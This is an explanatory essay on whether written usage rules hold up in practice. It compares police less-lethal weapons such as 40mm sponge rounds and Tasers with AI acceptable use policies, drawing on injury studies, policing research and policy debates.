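# Do usage rules for AI hold up in the field? Evidence from police weapons and from AI deployments

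## Usage rules, the people who must follow them, and why police weapons are a test case

A usage policy is a written statement of what people may and may not do with a product, and under what conditions. Companies that release artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish such policies, and companies that make police weapons issue similar instructions. The company that writes the rules, called the supplier here, seldom sees anyone follow them. It sells the product to a deploying organisation, such as a police force, a hospital or a ministry, which gives it to an operator, such as the officer who pulls the trigger or the employee who types the request. The operator works for somebody else, may be hurried or frightened, and may never have read the rules. Many of the rules operators are supposed to follow are also design-time rules, meaning that someone set them before deployment without knowing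 the situation in which they would apply.

Police forces have long worked under this arrangement. Their less-lethal weapons, meant to subdue people without killing them, go back at least to the sawn-off broom handles that Physicians for Human Rights traced to riots in Singapore in the 1880s (*Health Impacts of Crowd-Control Weapons*). The modern versions come with rules about distance, target area and duration. An investigator can in principle measure all three, and a breach can put someone in hospital, so doctors, courts and journalists have recorded what happened. The record for AI deployments is much shorter. The comparison is limited because an AI model does far more kinds of thing than a launcher does, but the roles of supplier, deploying organisation and operator are similar enough in both cases to make police weapons a useful test case.

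### Three layers of rules

An officer with a 40mm launcher, a shoulder-fired weapon that shoots foam-nosed rounds, stands under three sets of rules at once.

The first rules are the supplier's instructions. Defense Technology, in its specification sheet *40MM eXact iMpact Sponge Round* (2020), sets a minimum safe range of 5 feet (1.5 metres), directs the shooter to the buttocks, thighs and knees, and tells buyers to use the round only as instructed. For an AI model, the counterpart is the acceptable use policy. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a survey of 30 developers, describes these policies as lists of content that users may not generate and activities they may not pursue, such as fraud or weapons development. Developers make the lists binding by writing them into terms of service or licences. An AI supplier that runs the model on its own computers can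 cut off a customer who breaks the terms, but a weapon maker cannot disable a foam round it has already sold.

The deploying organisation then adds its own policy. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) approves only this one round for its launchers. LAPD's *40mm Less-Lethal Launcher* (2023) permits shots from 5 to 75 feet, although the supplier puts the maximum effective range at 131 feet. The department also moved the first point of aim to the navel or beltline, and officers may not target the head, neck, spine, groin or kidneys unless the situation justifies lethal force. They must give a verbal warning when feasible. An archived Minneapolis Police Department policy kept the supplier's target areas but barred the use of 40mm launchers for crowd management. An AI customer can add rules in the same way. A hospital might let its staff draft letters with a language model but forbid them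 to calculate doses with it, even if the supplier allows that use.

Law is the third layer. Section 13652 of the California Penal Code allows only officers with specific training to use projectiles or chemical agents at a protest, and only to meet a threat of death or serious injury or to bring a dangerous and unlawful situation under control. They must announce what they are about to fire, where reasonable, and give people a chance to leave. They may not aim projectiles at the head, neck "or any other vital organs". Agencies may adopt stricter policies. AI law is less developed here. Klyman noted that the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies but not to enforce them, while China's 2023 measures require suppliers to act against illegal use by warning users, limiting functions or suspending service.

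Suppliers write with the other two layers in mind. Combined Systems' *4557 40MM Sponge, Smokeless, Spin Stabilized* (2021), a rival maker's sheet, describes injuries from the company's products as temporary provided that officers follow both the company's training guidelines and "the individual agency's policy". The claim therefore depends heavily on a policy the supplier did not write and may never have seen.

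### The weapons and their instructions

**Kinetic impact projectiles** are designed to hurt people by hitting the body without penetrating it. Physicians for Human Rights sorts them into solid rubber or plastic bullets, bean-bag rounds (cloth bags of small metal pellets), sponge rounds with a softer nose, and cartridges that scatter many pellets. Instructions typically give a minimum distance and list body areas to avoid. Combined Systems, for example, warns that a hit to the head, neck, thorax, heart or spine can kill.

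The right distance depends on which round is in the launcher. Defense Technology's *40MM eXact iMpact Extended Range Sponge Round* (2020) describes a projectile that has the same diameter, length and weight as the standard one but flies faster and needs more than six times the distance. The company also sells a round with two settings, opened and closed, described in its *40mm eXact iMpact Adjustable Range* (2020).

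| Round | Speed (feet per second) | Minimum safe range | Maximum effective range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 345 | 5 ft | 131 ft |
| Extended range | 400 | 33 ft | 230 ft |
| Adjustable, opened | 315 | 5 ft | 131 ft |
| Adjustable, closed | 425 | 131 ft | 230 ft |

**Conducted electrical weapons**, mainly sold under the Taser brand, fire probes on thin wires that send pulses of current through the body, making the muscles contract so that the person can't control them. In its *TASER 10 User Manual* (2026), Axon tells officers to avoid hitting the head, eyes, throat, chest and groin when possible, and it sets each shock to five seconds by default. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice, in a model policy for police forces, adds a verbal warning and a limit of three five-second cycles, or 15 seconds in total.

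The Taser also has a built-in limit, and Axon lets each police force choose among three options. With "Hard Stop", the current ends after five seconds even if the officer keeps squeezing the trigger, and the officer must deliberately press a switch to give another shock. With "Switch Override", the officer can prolong the shock by holding that switch. With the limit disabled, the officer can prolong it by holding the trigger. So the supplier builds the restriction, and the deploying organisation decides how far it applies to the operator. AI suppliers face a similar choice when they decide which safeguards a business customer may turn off.

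**Chemical irritants** include tear gas and pepper spray, which causes burning pain, swelling of the skin and eyes, and laboured breathing. Police cannot aim a cloud of gas at one part of the body, so the rules deal mainly with warnings, time to get away and who may give the order. In California, only a commanding officer at the scene of a protest may authorise tear gas.

Batons and police dogs belong to the same family. A dog may do no more than bark, or it may bite and hold.

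### Compliance rate and the missing denominator

The compliance rate is the share of all uses that keep to the rule:

compliance rate = uses that kept to the rule ÷ all uses

To calculate the share of uses that break the rules, someone has to count every use and judge each one. Police forces and newspapers usually publish other figures, most often counts of injuries or of substantiated complaints, which are those that investigators found the evidence to support. Two hypothetical forces could each have ten substantiated complaints. If one fired its launchers 100 times and the other 10,000 times, the complaints would amount to 10% of uses in the first and 0.1% in the second. Even those percentages are only lower bounds on rule-breaking, because many people who are hit never complain, and many who do cannot prove their case.

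Los Angeles has better data than most places, but the data don't show how often officers break the usage rules. Under section 13652.1 of the California Penal Code, a police agency must publish a summary within 60 days whenever its officers use projectiles or chemical agents for crowd control, or within 90 days if it has good cause for the delay. The summary must describe the event and give the type of munition, the number of rounds, the documented injuries and the justification. It does not have to state how many rounds officers fired from too close or at a forbidden part of the body. For the protests of 6–14 June 2025, the LAPD reported 2,431 projectile rounds, 35 canisters of tear gas and 12 injuries, according to LAist's *LAPD officers used more than 2,400 crowd control munitions in June*. Twelve injuries in 2,431 rounds is about half of one percent, but this is not a rate of violation,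 because a round fired from four feet breaks the rule even if it misses, and a round fired from fifty feet into a thigh may leave a large bruise without breaking the rule.

The injury count looks low. LAist had earlier reported that the department recorded six wounded protesters for 8 June alone. If both counts were made on the same basis, that leaves six for the other eight days. Yet court documents identify more than a dozen people struck between 9 and 14 June, at least four of whom went to hospital. LAist's Rynning (2025) wrote that the LAPD released in December the missing figures for rounds fired, after the outlet had found four days of unreported use.

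Accounts from the street do not fill the gap. The California Highway Patrol (2025), which had 153 officers there, said in its summary for 8 June that they never used munitions indiscriminately. Human Rights Watch observers saw officers in the city fire launchers directly at protesters, sometimes at close range (*US Excessive Force Against LA Protesters*, 2025). Both accounts could be true, because the 40mm sponge round is made for direct fire and a direct shot does not in itself break any instruction. Neither account gives a proportion of all shots.

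Injury rates also depend on the choice of denominator. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 articles and found injury rates for conducted electrical weapons from 0 to 75.6%. Part of that spread probably comes from definitions. Two articles excluded puncture wounds from the probes, and most of the others did not specify whether they counted them. Some researchers divided injuries by the number of encounters, and others by the number of applications of force. One American data set in the review contains 893 incidents but 1,399 applications of force, so 100 injuries would be a rate of 11% per incident or 7% per application. A high injury rate does not necessarily mean misconduct. In the evidence that Nielsen and colleagues rated as high quality, police dogs injured 95.7% of the people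 they were set on, and a dog that bites and holds is doing what it was trained to do.

Even with a complete count, someone must still judge whether each use followed the rules. The LAPD accepts that officers sometimes deviate from its launcher directive in fast-moving encounters, but they must explain why, and a substantial deviation must meet a standard of reasonableness. Whether such a shot counts as compliant depends on who reviews the explanation. Taser uses are easier to count because the weapon logs every deployment and the force can upload the log.

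### Four reasons a rule fails

If a foam round hits a protester in the face from ten feet, we cannot tell from the injury alone why the usage rule failed, and the remedy depends on the reason.

The officer may not have known the rule. A motion before the Los Angeles City Council (2025) cited a review of the 2020 unrest that described a lack of training in the use of force and crowd control. An officer may also know the minimum distance for one round but not for another. One who has learned "five feet" will unknowingly break the supplier's rule by firing an extended-range round at twenty feet, or an adjustable round left closed. To prevent such mistakes, the LAPD approves only one round, marks its launchers green and has officers inspect the ammunition beforehand.

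The officer may also have known the rule but been unable to follow it in the conditions. Physicians for Human Rights, whose review of the medical literature links these projectiles to deaths and permanent disability, argue that many of them are lethal up close and inaccurate from afar, which leaves little room for a safe shot into a moving crowd. Equipment can also make a rule harder to follow. The LAPD warns that a lowered face shield can interfere with an officer's aim when the launcher's stock is not fully extended. Axon's Taser makes a sound that stops when the current stops, but Axon acknowledges in the manual that an officer under stress may not hear it. Training does little to prevent such failures. A different weapon might help, as might a rule that keeps officers out of these situations.

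Some officers choose to break the rule because they are angry, think it is wrong for the situation, or believe nobody will find out.

Last, the officer may read the rule differently from its author. California's statute repeatedly relies on what is "objectively reasonable", and two honest people watching the same video can disagree about that. Its limits on where officers may aim are also open to argument. An LAPD officer who aims at the navel follows the department's directive, but a lawyer could say that the abdomen is full of vital organs, which the statute puts off limits. AI policies have the same weakness. Klyman found that some developers banned misinformation outright, while others banned only verifiable falsehoods spread with intent to harm. He also found that one developer's ban on surveillance covered tracking people without their consent, while another's singled out military surveillance.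 An analyst who uses several models could easily apply one supplier's definition to another's product.

### The deterrence calculation

Punishment works mainly on operators who choose to break a rule. A simple calculation, familiar from the economics of crime, sets out what such an operator stands to lose:

expected cost of a violation = chance of detection × chance of a sanction once detected × size of the sanction

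Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer is tempted to fire from closer than the rule allows. There is a 10% chance that anyone finds out and a 20% chance that a supervisor then imposes a penalty, which is a suspension that costs ten days' pay. The expected cost is 0.10 × 0.20 × 10, or 0.2 days' pay. If the officer thinks the shot will save trouble worth one day's pay, the rule does not deter the officer from firing.

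Doubling the suspension to twenty days raises the expected cost to only 0.4 days' pay. If instead a camera records every shot and someone reviews every recording, detection is certain and the expected cost rises to two days' pay, which is more than the violation is worth. But if supervisors, now faced with ten times as many cases, penalise only 2% of them, the expected cost is 1.00 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 days' pay, the same as before the extra detection.

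The officer acts on a guess about these chances, and the guess may be far from the truth. The calculation also doesn't specify who bears the penalty. When an AI supplier bans an account, the deploying organisation bears the loss first, and the employee who broke the policy may feel it only if the employer passes it on. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the supplier usually cannot see how the model is used. Its own chance of detecting a violation is then close to zero, and so is the expected penalty it can impose, however severe the terms of the licence.

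## Four views on what makes a usage rule hold

The deterrence calculation doesn't show whether a police force can raise the chances of detection and punishment, or what to do about officers who break a rule unintentionally. Police researchers, civil liberties lawyers and police forces have argued about these problems for decades, and most of their arguments support one of four positions.

### Clear rules with management behind them

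In the 1970s, American law on when police could shoot was brief and permissive. James Fyfe, who worked at the New York City Police Academy, wrote in *Administrative Interventions Upon Police Shooting Discretion* (1978) that the only limits in many places were two common-law rules. Officers could shoot to defend life or to stop a fleeing felon, meaning someone escaping arrest for a serious crime. Many states had passed narrower statutes, but officers who broke them rarely faced consequences. Fyfe blamed the criminal process. Often the only civilian witness to a police shooting is the person shot, who may be dead. The prosecutor has to prove criminal intent, and an elected prosecutor also needs the police to cooperate in every other case.

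A police department that enforces its own rule avoids most of these obstacles. It can forbid shots that the law allows, require a report on every shot, and respond with retraining, a transfer or a disciplinary charge. New York City did this in 1972 with a directive that banned warning shots and barred officers from firing at a moving vehicle unless the people inside were using deadly force by some means other than the vehicle. The department's highest-ranking officer chaired a board that reviewed officers' shots. An officer who had fired with good reason could safely report it but would face a charge for not reporting it. Because the department raised the chances of detection and of a sanction, the sanction could stay fairly small and still deter officers.

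The wording of the rule matters too. Fyfe cited earlier research that found many departments' shooting rules vague or self-contradictory, perhaps on purpose, and doubted that such rules affected anyone's conduct. Reviewers can enforce a ban on warning shots because they only need to establish whether the officer fired one. The same New York directive also told officers to use the minimum force consistent with their mission, which is much harder to enforce because reviewers must judge how much force was necessary.

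In *Police Shooting* (1988), Fyfe argued that differences between cities in how often police shot people came largely from each department's philosophy and policy, not from how dangerous the city was. He focused particularly on "elective" shootings, the ones officers could have chosen not to make. A rule can do little about a gunfight that somebody else starts, but a police chief can decide whether officers may shoot at a fleeing burglar.

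The criminologists William Terrill and Eugene Paoline extended the argument to less-lethal force. Many American departments use a force continuum, a scale that ranks kinds of force by severity and often matches them to levels of resistance. *Assessing Police Use of Force Policy and Outcomes* (Terrill, Paoline and Ingram, 2011) found that these scales differed widely. Charlotte-Mecklenburg allowed a Taser only against someone who did more than resist defensively, while Albuquerque allowed one against someone who resisted only in words. Departments had picked their scales without evidence about which worked best. Terrill and Paoline later compared three agencies in *Police Use of Less Lethal Force* (2017) and advised chiefs to consider a stricter policy if they want their officers to use less force. Some police managers agree, at least about particular rules. The Police Executive Research Forum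 (PERF, 2020) recommends that every agency adopt a ban like New York's on shooting at vehicles.

If this position is right, when a department tightens a rule and reviews each use of force, the kinds of force it newly forbids should soon fall, and by more than the kinds it still allows. Changes in crime or in the number of arrests should not explain the difference, and officers should not get hurt more often. Departments with strict rules should also use less force than similar departments with loose ones. If a chief issues a rule but nobody reviews what officers do, little should change.

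### Discretion and weak discipline

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that the daily decisions of "street-level bureaucrats" add up to the policy that citizens experience, whatever the legislature or the police chief wrote down. He used the term for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over what happens to them, such as police officers, teachers, welfare workers and lower-court judges.

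Lipsky thought discretion would survive most attempts to remove it, because the work depends on it. Encounters with citizens vary too much to script. If officers were given instructions for every hostile encounter, he expected them to refuse to go out or to avoid the dangerous ones. The public also wants officials to make allowances for individual circumstances. Writing more rules can even give officers more choice, because they don't have time to enforce every law against every infraction and must pick which ones to act on.

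Workers and managers also want different things. Officers want to get through the shift safely and keep control over how they do the job, while managers want results that will stand up to criticism. Lipsky expected workers to follow the policies that managers back with serious sanctions, but managers can do this for only a few policies at a time. Managers also depend on the people they supervise. Officers who dislike a captain can stop making vice arrests, or enforce parking rules so rigidly that they infuriate the public. Civil service protections make it hard to dismiss anyone. Supervisors therefore compromise, sometimes over serious matters. Lipsky wrote that brutality is against police policy, but that supervisors may think they have to overlook some of it if they want officers to risk assault.

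Supervisors learn what happened mainly from the officers' own records, which Lipsky described as sketchy and written to guard against later criticism. An officer's partner may have seen everything, but police norms oblige partners to shield each other. Fyfe found a possible example of self-protective reporting in New York. After the ban on warning shots, more officers reported that they had tripped on a kerb and fired into the air by accident.

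People can also defeat a rule without openly breaking it. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, limited applicants' offers to the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many employees disliked the rule and wanted to keep serving their traditional clients, who were elderly, white and poor. While the rule remained in force, they kept choosing who lived where by telling favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies and processing the others routinely. Files also went missing, and housing managers failed to report vacancies.

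Lipsky didn't think this kind of resistance was always bad. When New York State imposed severe mandatory sentences on drug dealers, addicts who occasionally sold a dose of methadone faced life imprisonment. A district attorney charged them with lesser crimes instead, and newspaper editorials praised him.

Managers now have more ways to watch their staff than they did in 1980. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* defends Lipsky against commentators who believe that procedures, budgets and surveillance have ended frontline discretion. Some of his argument seems to hold even with better records. A Taser's log gives the length of each shock, so a supervisor can easily enforce a limit on duration, but it doesn't show whether the person had already stopped resisting. Lipsky warned that workers concentrate on whatever managers measure, sometimes at the expense of the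 rest of the job.

Discipline is the other weak point, and New York City is the usual example. Its Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB) investigates complaints against officers and recommends penalties, but the police commissioner makes the final decision, as the CCRB's *Annual Report for 2025* acknowledges. French's *The NYPD Has Final Say on Civilian Oversight* (2026) argues that the police department controls nearly every step of the process. The Legal Aid Society's *Undisciplined Unpunished Summary of the Report on NYPDs Disciplinary System* (2024) cites a report on the department, which concluded that officers who carry out unconstitutional stops are "rarely, if ever" disciplined, even when the board has found misconduct.

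The CCRB reported that the commissioner agreed with its recommendations 26% of the time in 2024 and 86% in 2025, although the later figure leaves out cases that the board's own prosecutors handle. If the change lasts, weak discipline in New York was at least partly a choice by the people in charge, not an inevitable result of discretion.

Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), makes a related argument about AI in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (2024). Police departments and the companies that sell face recognition warn officers that a match is only a lead, and that they must investigate further before an arrest. Some officers ignore this warning, Wessler writes, but it can also fail when they obey it. The software finds faces that resemble the suspect's. If an officer then shows a witness one of those faces in a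 line-up with five other photographs, the witness is likely to pick it because it looks most like the suspect. The officer has investigated further, but the witness's choice depends on the software's match and may repeat its mistake.

Wessler says he doesn't know why the warnings fail. He lists possible causes, including a tendency to trust computers, poor training, pressure to close cases, racism and a lack of consequences. Better training or stricter discipline might address some of these, but he wants strong bans instead because, he argues, police have had their chance to show they could use the technology carefully.

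On this view, a new rule should change the paperwork more than the conduct. Officers would give reasons that the rule permits, and exceptions would multiply. Compliance would be best on whatever supervisors count, and may get worse on other things. Investigators would substantiate complaints, but no penalty would follow. Conduct should improve, however, if a department starts to punish violations reliably.

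### The wrong tool for the setting

Perfect compliance would not help much if the tool causes harm even when people follow the instructions. For a weapon that fires projectiles, the relationship is:

serious injuries = rounds fired × (share breaking the rule × injury rate when broken + share keeping the rule × injury rate when kept)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officers fire 1,000 rounds and break the rule with 20% of them. If 5% of the rounds that break the rule seriously injure someone, and 2% of the compliant rounds do, there will be 10 serious injuries from violations and 16 from compliant rounds. Perfect compliance would reduce the total from 26 to 20. But if only 0.1% of compliant rounds cause a serious injury, perfect compliance would reduce the total from about 11 to 1. A chief deciding whether to spend money on training or on a different weapon needs to know both injury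 rates.

Rohini Haar and colleagues believe kinetic impact projectiles fail this test at protests. In *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings*, a review of the medical literature, they concluded that the projectiles do not appear appropriate for crowd control because they are inherently inaccurate, are open to misuse, and can kill or permanently disable people.

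A rule about target areas depends on the round going roughly where the officer aims. If a round lands within 10 centimetres of the aiming point at 10 metres, and the scatter grows in proportion to distance, it could land 30 centimetres off at 30 metres, enough for a shot at the upper thigh to hit the groin. Moving closer reduces the scatter but brings back the danger Physicians for Human Rights described, that rounds can kill at short range.

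Haar and colleagues also count the potential for misuse against the weapon. They would say that if we can predict that frightened officers will fire at faces, we should consider that before issuing the launcher, and not treat each injury as one officer's failure. This makes their position partly compatible with Lipsky's. Lipsky explains why officers will break the rules, and Haar and colleagues conclude that police should not have a weapon whose safety depends on officers following those rules.

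A police force can respond by withdrawing the weapon from protests, choosing a different one, or relying on a built-in limit. Axon's five-second "Hard Stop" on the Taser works even if the officer doesn't know the rule, is panicking or is angry. But a built-in limit can only control what the product can measure, which for the Taser includes time but not whether someone has surrendered.

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) apply a similar argument to AI in policing. They distinguish narrow AI, which performs one defined task such as comparing two faces, from general-purpose AI, which attempts whatever a user can describe in words. To build a narrow tool, developers have to decide what counts as a correct answer and test the tool against examples. They thereby learn how often it is wrong and can check whether it makes more mistakes about some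 groups than others. The officer using it receives a score or a possible match and adds information the tool lacks.

No one can measure the error rate of a general-purpose model in the same way, because its range of tasks has no limit and many of its answers are open-ended prose. Most guidance for police therefore relies on a rule that a person must review the output. Sam Relins and Daniel Birks think this rule defeats itself, because police can't get the full time savings and also review the output properly. If a model summarises a case file, a reviewer has to read the file to find out what the summary omitted, which is the work the model was supposed to save. A reviewer who doesn't read the file has only the summary to go on, and its fluency doesn't show whether it is right.

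Relins and Birks also object to rules that demand extra care only for "high-stakes" uses. An officer may treat the summary of an incident report as routine paperwork, but a supervisor may later rely on it to decide whether someone needs protection. The officer can't reliably apply the rule when generating the summary, because the stakes depend on how others use it.

They recommend that police prefer narrow tools where suitable ones exist or can be built. They also want a pause in operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have evaluated it on specific police tasks. The pause would also cover products that look narrow but run on a general-purpose model.

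Their argument about review is most convincing when checking takes about as long as doing the work. But if a model points to the page where a witness mentions a red car, an officer can check it in seconds, though the officer still won't learn about a second witness the model missed. So the case for a pause is stronger for summaries and assessments than for searches whose results an officer can look up.

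If this view is right, researchers should find many serious injuries even when officers hit people from a permitted distance while aiming at a permitted part of the body. Much of the harm would continue despite better training and stricter instructions. Withdrawing the tool would end that harm, unless officers replaced it with something as bad. With general-purpose AI, mistakes should get past staff even when they carry out the review they were told to do.

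### Outside restrictions and the cost of hesitation

Many police officers and officials think rules written in advance can't do all this. In *The Invisible Rules*, Meyn (2021) quotes officials responsible for police training in several states. The head of the Alaska Police Standards Council told an interviewer that "you cannot reduce use of force to a hard and fast rule", and an instructor in Idaho said it was impossible to say what an officer must do in a given situation. On this view, the officer in an encounter knows more about it than whoever wrote the rule.

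A bad rule can also put the officer in danger. Fyfe reported the objection that officers who expect others to second-guess their split-second decisions at leisure will be reluctant to shoot when necessary. Lipsky wrote that police reformers had no adequate answer to officers who said they needed the greatest possible discretion to protect themselves, even though an officer's quick reaction may provoke the behaviour the officer fears.

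We can put the hesitation argument into a simple model. Let p be the chance, in the officer's judgement, that the person ahead is about to attack. If the officer waits and the attack comes, the cost is L. If the officer fires and no attack was coming, the cost is C, which includes any punishment. An officer who weighs these costs will fire when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p > C ÷ (C + L)

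If L is 8 and C is 2, the officer fires when the chance of an attack is above 20%. If stricter discipline raises C to 6, the officer waits until the chance is above 43%. The rule therefore changes what happens in encounters where the chance is between 20% and 43%. If the officer judges the chances correctly, nobody was about to attack in most of those encounters, and the rule has prevented a needless injury. In the others, someone was about to attack, and the officer may get hurt by waiting. Supporters of strict rules want to prevent needless injuries, while opponents fear that officers will get hurt. Without real numbers, we can't use the model to determine which effect matters more.

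Force continuums have drawn similar complaints. Terrill and colleagues list critics who say these scales hamper decisions, make officers fear liability and go further than the law requires. Colorado Springs arranged its force options in a wheel, with deadly force next to the mildest physical holds, so that officers would not feel they had to escalate one step at a time.

The City of Los Angeles used the hesitation argument in court after a federal judge barred its officers from using less-lethal munitions against journalists and nonviolent protesters. The city said the judge's rules put officers at risk of hesitating in chaotic situations, and lawyers for the city and the Department of Homeland Security called the ban impractical and overly broad, according to a Los Angeles Times story, *Federal Judge Bars Los Angeles Police From Using Some 'Less-Lethal' Weapons* (2026). However, the LAPD's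 own rules on warnings and target areas could also make an officer hesitate. If the city accepts those rules but objects to the judge's, it may be more concerned about who writes the rules than about hesitation.

A separate argument is about authority. Its supporters say the organisation that uses a tool should decide how to use it within the law, because that organisation answers to voters and courts for the results. The US Department of Defense has taken this position with AI suppliers, insisting on the freedom to use their models for any lawful purpose. A supplier that adds its own limits puts a private company's judgement above that of elected officials, about operations the company may know little about. A government has more reason to resent an AI supplier that forbids surveillance than a weapon maker that prints a minimum distance on a specification sheet, because the AI supplier is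 telling it what goals it may pursue, while the weapon maker is giving technical advice.

The New York City Police Benevolent Association, the city's main police union, objects to outside oversight on different grounds. In *PBA Publishes Report on CCRB Bias and Injustice* (2026), it said that the complaint board is unfair and that this erodes officers' rights and threatens public safety. Its president noted that there was only one complaint for every 1,639 calls, though most calls involve no force.

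The authority argument depends on the premise that the user is accountable. If French and the Legal Aid Society are right about New York, leaving decisions to the police department has often meant that nobody was held accountable for misconduct. A defender of the argument could reply that the city should then fix its own disciplinary system, and that a judge or a supplier with a contract to protect is a poor substitute.

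If restrictions cause dangerous hesitation, injuries to officers or bystanders should rise after a court or department tightens a rule, and officers should report that they held back when they needed to act. If the claim about authority is right, police forces and ministries will follow rules they wrote themselves more readily than rules from outside, and will appeal, delay or find another supplier when an outsider insists.

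### Where the views part

Fyfe and Lipsky disagree less than it might seem. Both expect officers to ignore a rule that nobody enforces and to pay attention to one with serious sanctions behind it. Fyfe thinks a determined chief can provide that enforcement, while Lipsky doubts that any chief can do so for more than a few rules at once. Hardly anyone on any side objects to every fixed rule, either, as PERF's support for a ban on shooting at vehicles shows. The disagreements that evidence could help to settle are narrower:

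- How many serious injuries happen when officers follow the instructions? A large share would support Haar and colleagues. If most injuries come from violations, rules and training have more to offer.
- After a department tightens a rule, do officers act differently or only write different reports? And does anyone get hurt because an officer hesitated?
- Can cameras, logs and reviews reach the decisions that Lipsky thought supervisors could not see?
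- When a police force's own managers don't want to enforce a rule, can a court, a complaint board or the cost of lawsuits make them?
- Do police who use AI carry out the checks that their rules require, and do those checks catch mistakes?
- Can an AI supplier enforce its policy against customers who pay it, and what happens when the customer is a government that claims the right to decide for itself?
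- If a remedy works for launchers and Tasers, is there a good reason to expect it to work for software that can perform thousands of different tasks?

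## Do injuries come from breaking the instructions or from the weapon itself?

None of the main injury reviews gives separate injury rates for compliant and non-compliant uses, which we would need to tell how much of the harm comes from operators and how much from the weapons. Doctors usually know where a projectile hit someone but not how far away the officer stood. Police records show how long an officer fired a Taser but often contain little about the injury.

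The evidence supports different answers for different weapons. Rubber scattershot can blind people at distances the rules permit, while many deaths after Taser shocks and restraint followed avoidable breaches of the rules by officers. For single rubber and foam rounds, the published data don't show precisely what share of injuries comes from breaking the rules and what share from the weapon itself.

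### Rubber bullets in the medical literature

The main evidence on rubber bullets is *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings*, the review behind the argument that police should not use these weapons at protests. Haar (2017) and four co-authors searched medical and academic databases for studies in any language published between January 1990 and June 2017. They accepted studies from any setting, including protests, arrests, prisons and police training. They excluded case series with fewer than five people, experiments on animals or corpses, and studies that didn't adequately document what caused the injuries. They kept 26 of 3,228 articles.

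These studies covered 1,984 injured people, of whom 53 died and 300 suffered a permanent disability. Strikes to the head and neck accounted for 49.1% of the deaths and 82.6% of the disabilities. The survivors had 2,135 injuries, and the reviewers classed 71% of them as severe. Their definition was broad and included any injury that needed professional treatment, such as a cut that needed stitches.

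The results support the usual advice to aim at the legs. Only one person died from a limb injury, and 7 of 738 limb injuries (about 1%) caused a permanent disability. By contrast, more than four in five eye injuries caused blindness.

But the 26 studies aren't a fair sample of everyone hit by a projectile. Judging by their titles, seven of them covered only eye injuries. Those seven included 294 of the 1,984 people but 249 of the 300 disabilities. In the other 19 studies, about 3% of the people had a permanent disability. Two studies account for 27 of the 53 deaths. One, from Israel, consisted of 17 people who had all died, and the other followed 29 children with brain wounds, 10 of whom died.

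The review therefore shows the harm these projectiles can cause, and that a hit to the head is far more dangerous than a hit to the leg, but not that someone hit by a rubber bullet has a 3% chance of dying or a 15% chance of permanent disability. Haar and co-authors listed publication bias and selection bias among the review's limitations and declined to estimate how common such injuries are.

Many of the weapons also differ from those that American police fire at protests. Projectiles containing metal caused 237 of the 300 disabilities. This category includes bean-bag rounds, but most of the people in it were hit by rubber-coated metal bullets or metal-plastic composites in Israel or the Palestinian territories. Only 14 people in the review came from a study of attenuated energy projectiles, which have a hollow nose that collapses on impact. None of the 14 died, and one was permanently disabled.

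### Too close or too far away

Eight of the 26 articles noted either that police had fired from closer than they should have, or that injuries were worse at shorter range. Only the first is evidence of rule-breaking, because injuries could be worse at shorter range even if every officer obeyed the minimum distance. In most cases nobody could establish the exact distance, but forensic evidence and case records suggested that officers had fired from closer than manufacturers recommend. The other 18 articles noted neither, but officers may still have fired from too close in the cases they cover. *Literature Review of Case Reports Regarding NLW Thoracic Impacts* (Andrei, Robbe and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that severity depends heavily on distance and on the part of the body hit.

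Moving back makes the projectiles less accurate, and several studies in Haar's review described officers hitting bystanders and peaceful demonstrators instead of the person they meant to hit. An officer has a usable range only if the round becomes safe before it becomes too inaccurate:

minimum safe distance ≤ firing distance ≤ margin for error ÷ scatter per metre

If shots scatter by 1 centimetre for every metre, the invented figure used earlier, and the aiming point on the thigh is 15 centimetres from the groin, an officer can fire from up to 15 metres away without the scatter reaching the groin. Defense Technology's standard sponge round has a minimum distance of 5 feet (1.5 metres), which leaves a usable range of more than 13 metres. The extended-range round has a minimum of 33 feet (10 metres), which leaves 5 metres. The adjustable round, when left closed, has a minimum of 131 feet (40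 metres), so no distance meets both limits.

How much room the officer has therefore depends on both the round and whether the printed minimum is correct. Haar and co-authors wrote that safe distances vary widely between weapons, countries and manufacturers and are not well validated. People can also move while the round is in flight. At its launch speed of 105 metres per second, the standard round takes about a seventh of a second to travel 15 metres, and someone running at 3 metres per second covers more than 40 centimetres in that time.

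Haar and co-authors also argued that the weapon doesn't suit what police want to do at a protest. To arrest a stone-thrower, officers have to get close, where the rounds are most dangerous. To disperse a crowd, they fire from further away, where they are likely to hit the wrong person, and the people they hit may be in too much pain to walk away.

The argument is weaker when an officer with a clear view wants to stop one attacker ten metres away. Amnesty International has often documented misuse of these weapons and responded with detailed guidance on preventing it (2023). That guidance makes sense only if police can sometimes use the weapons acceptably.

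### Where the round landed and where the officer aimed

The protests in Los Angeles after the murder of George Floyd show how hard it is to infer a violation from an injury. *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles* (Pearl, Torbati and Geiderman, 2021) describes 14 patients who came to one trauma centre's emergency department with projectile injuries from a single weekend. One had bleeding in the brain, another had a ruptured testicle, and 78% had injuries to the face or head, although LAPD policy was to avoid the head.

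Some of these injuries may have occurred because officers ignored the policy. In other cases, the officer may have aimed at the beltline and missed, or the person may have ducked. Three of the patients had metal fragments in their faces, which the doctors suspected came from pellet rounds, and nobody can aim each pellet separately. Pearl and colleagues couldn't determine the range, the aim or even which organisation had fired. They also cited a report that LAPD officers had received a single two-hour training session on 40mm rounds, so poor marksmanship is a plausible explanation for some of the injuries.

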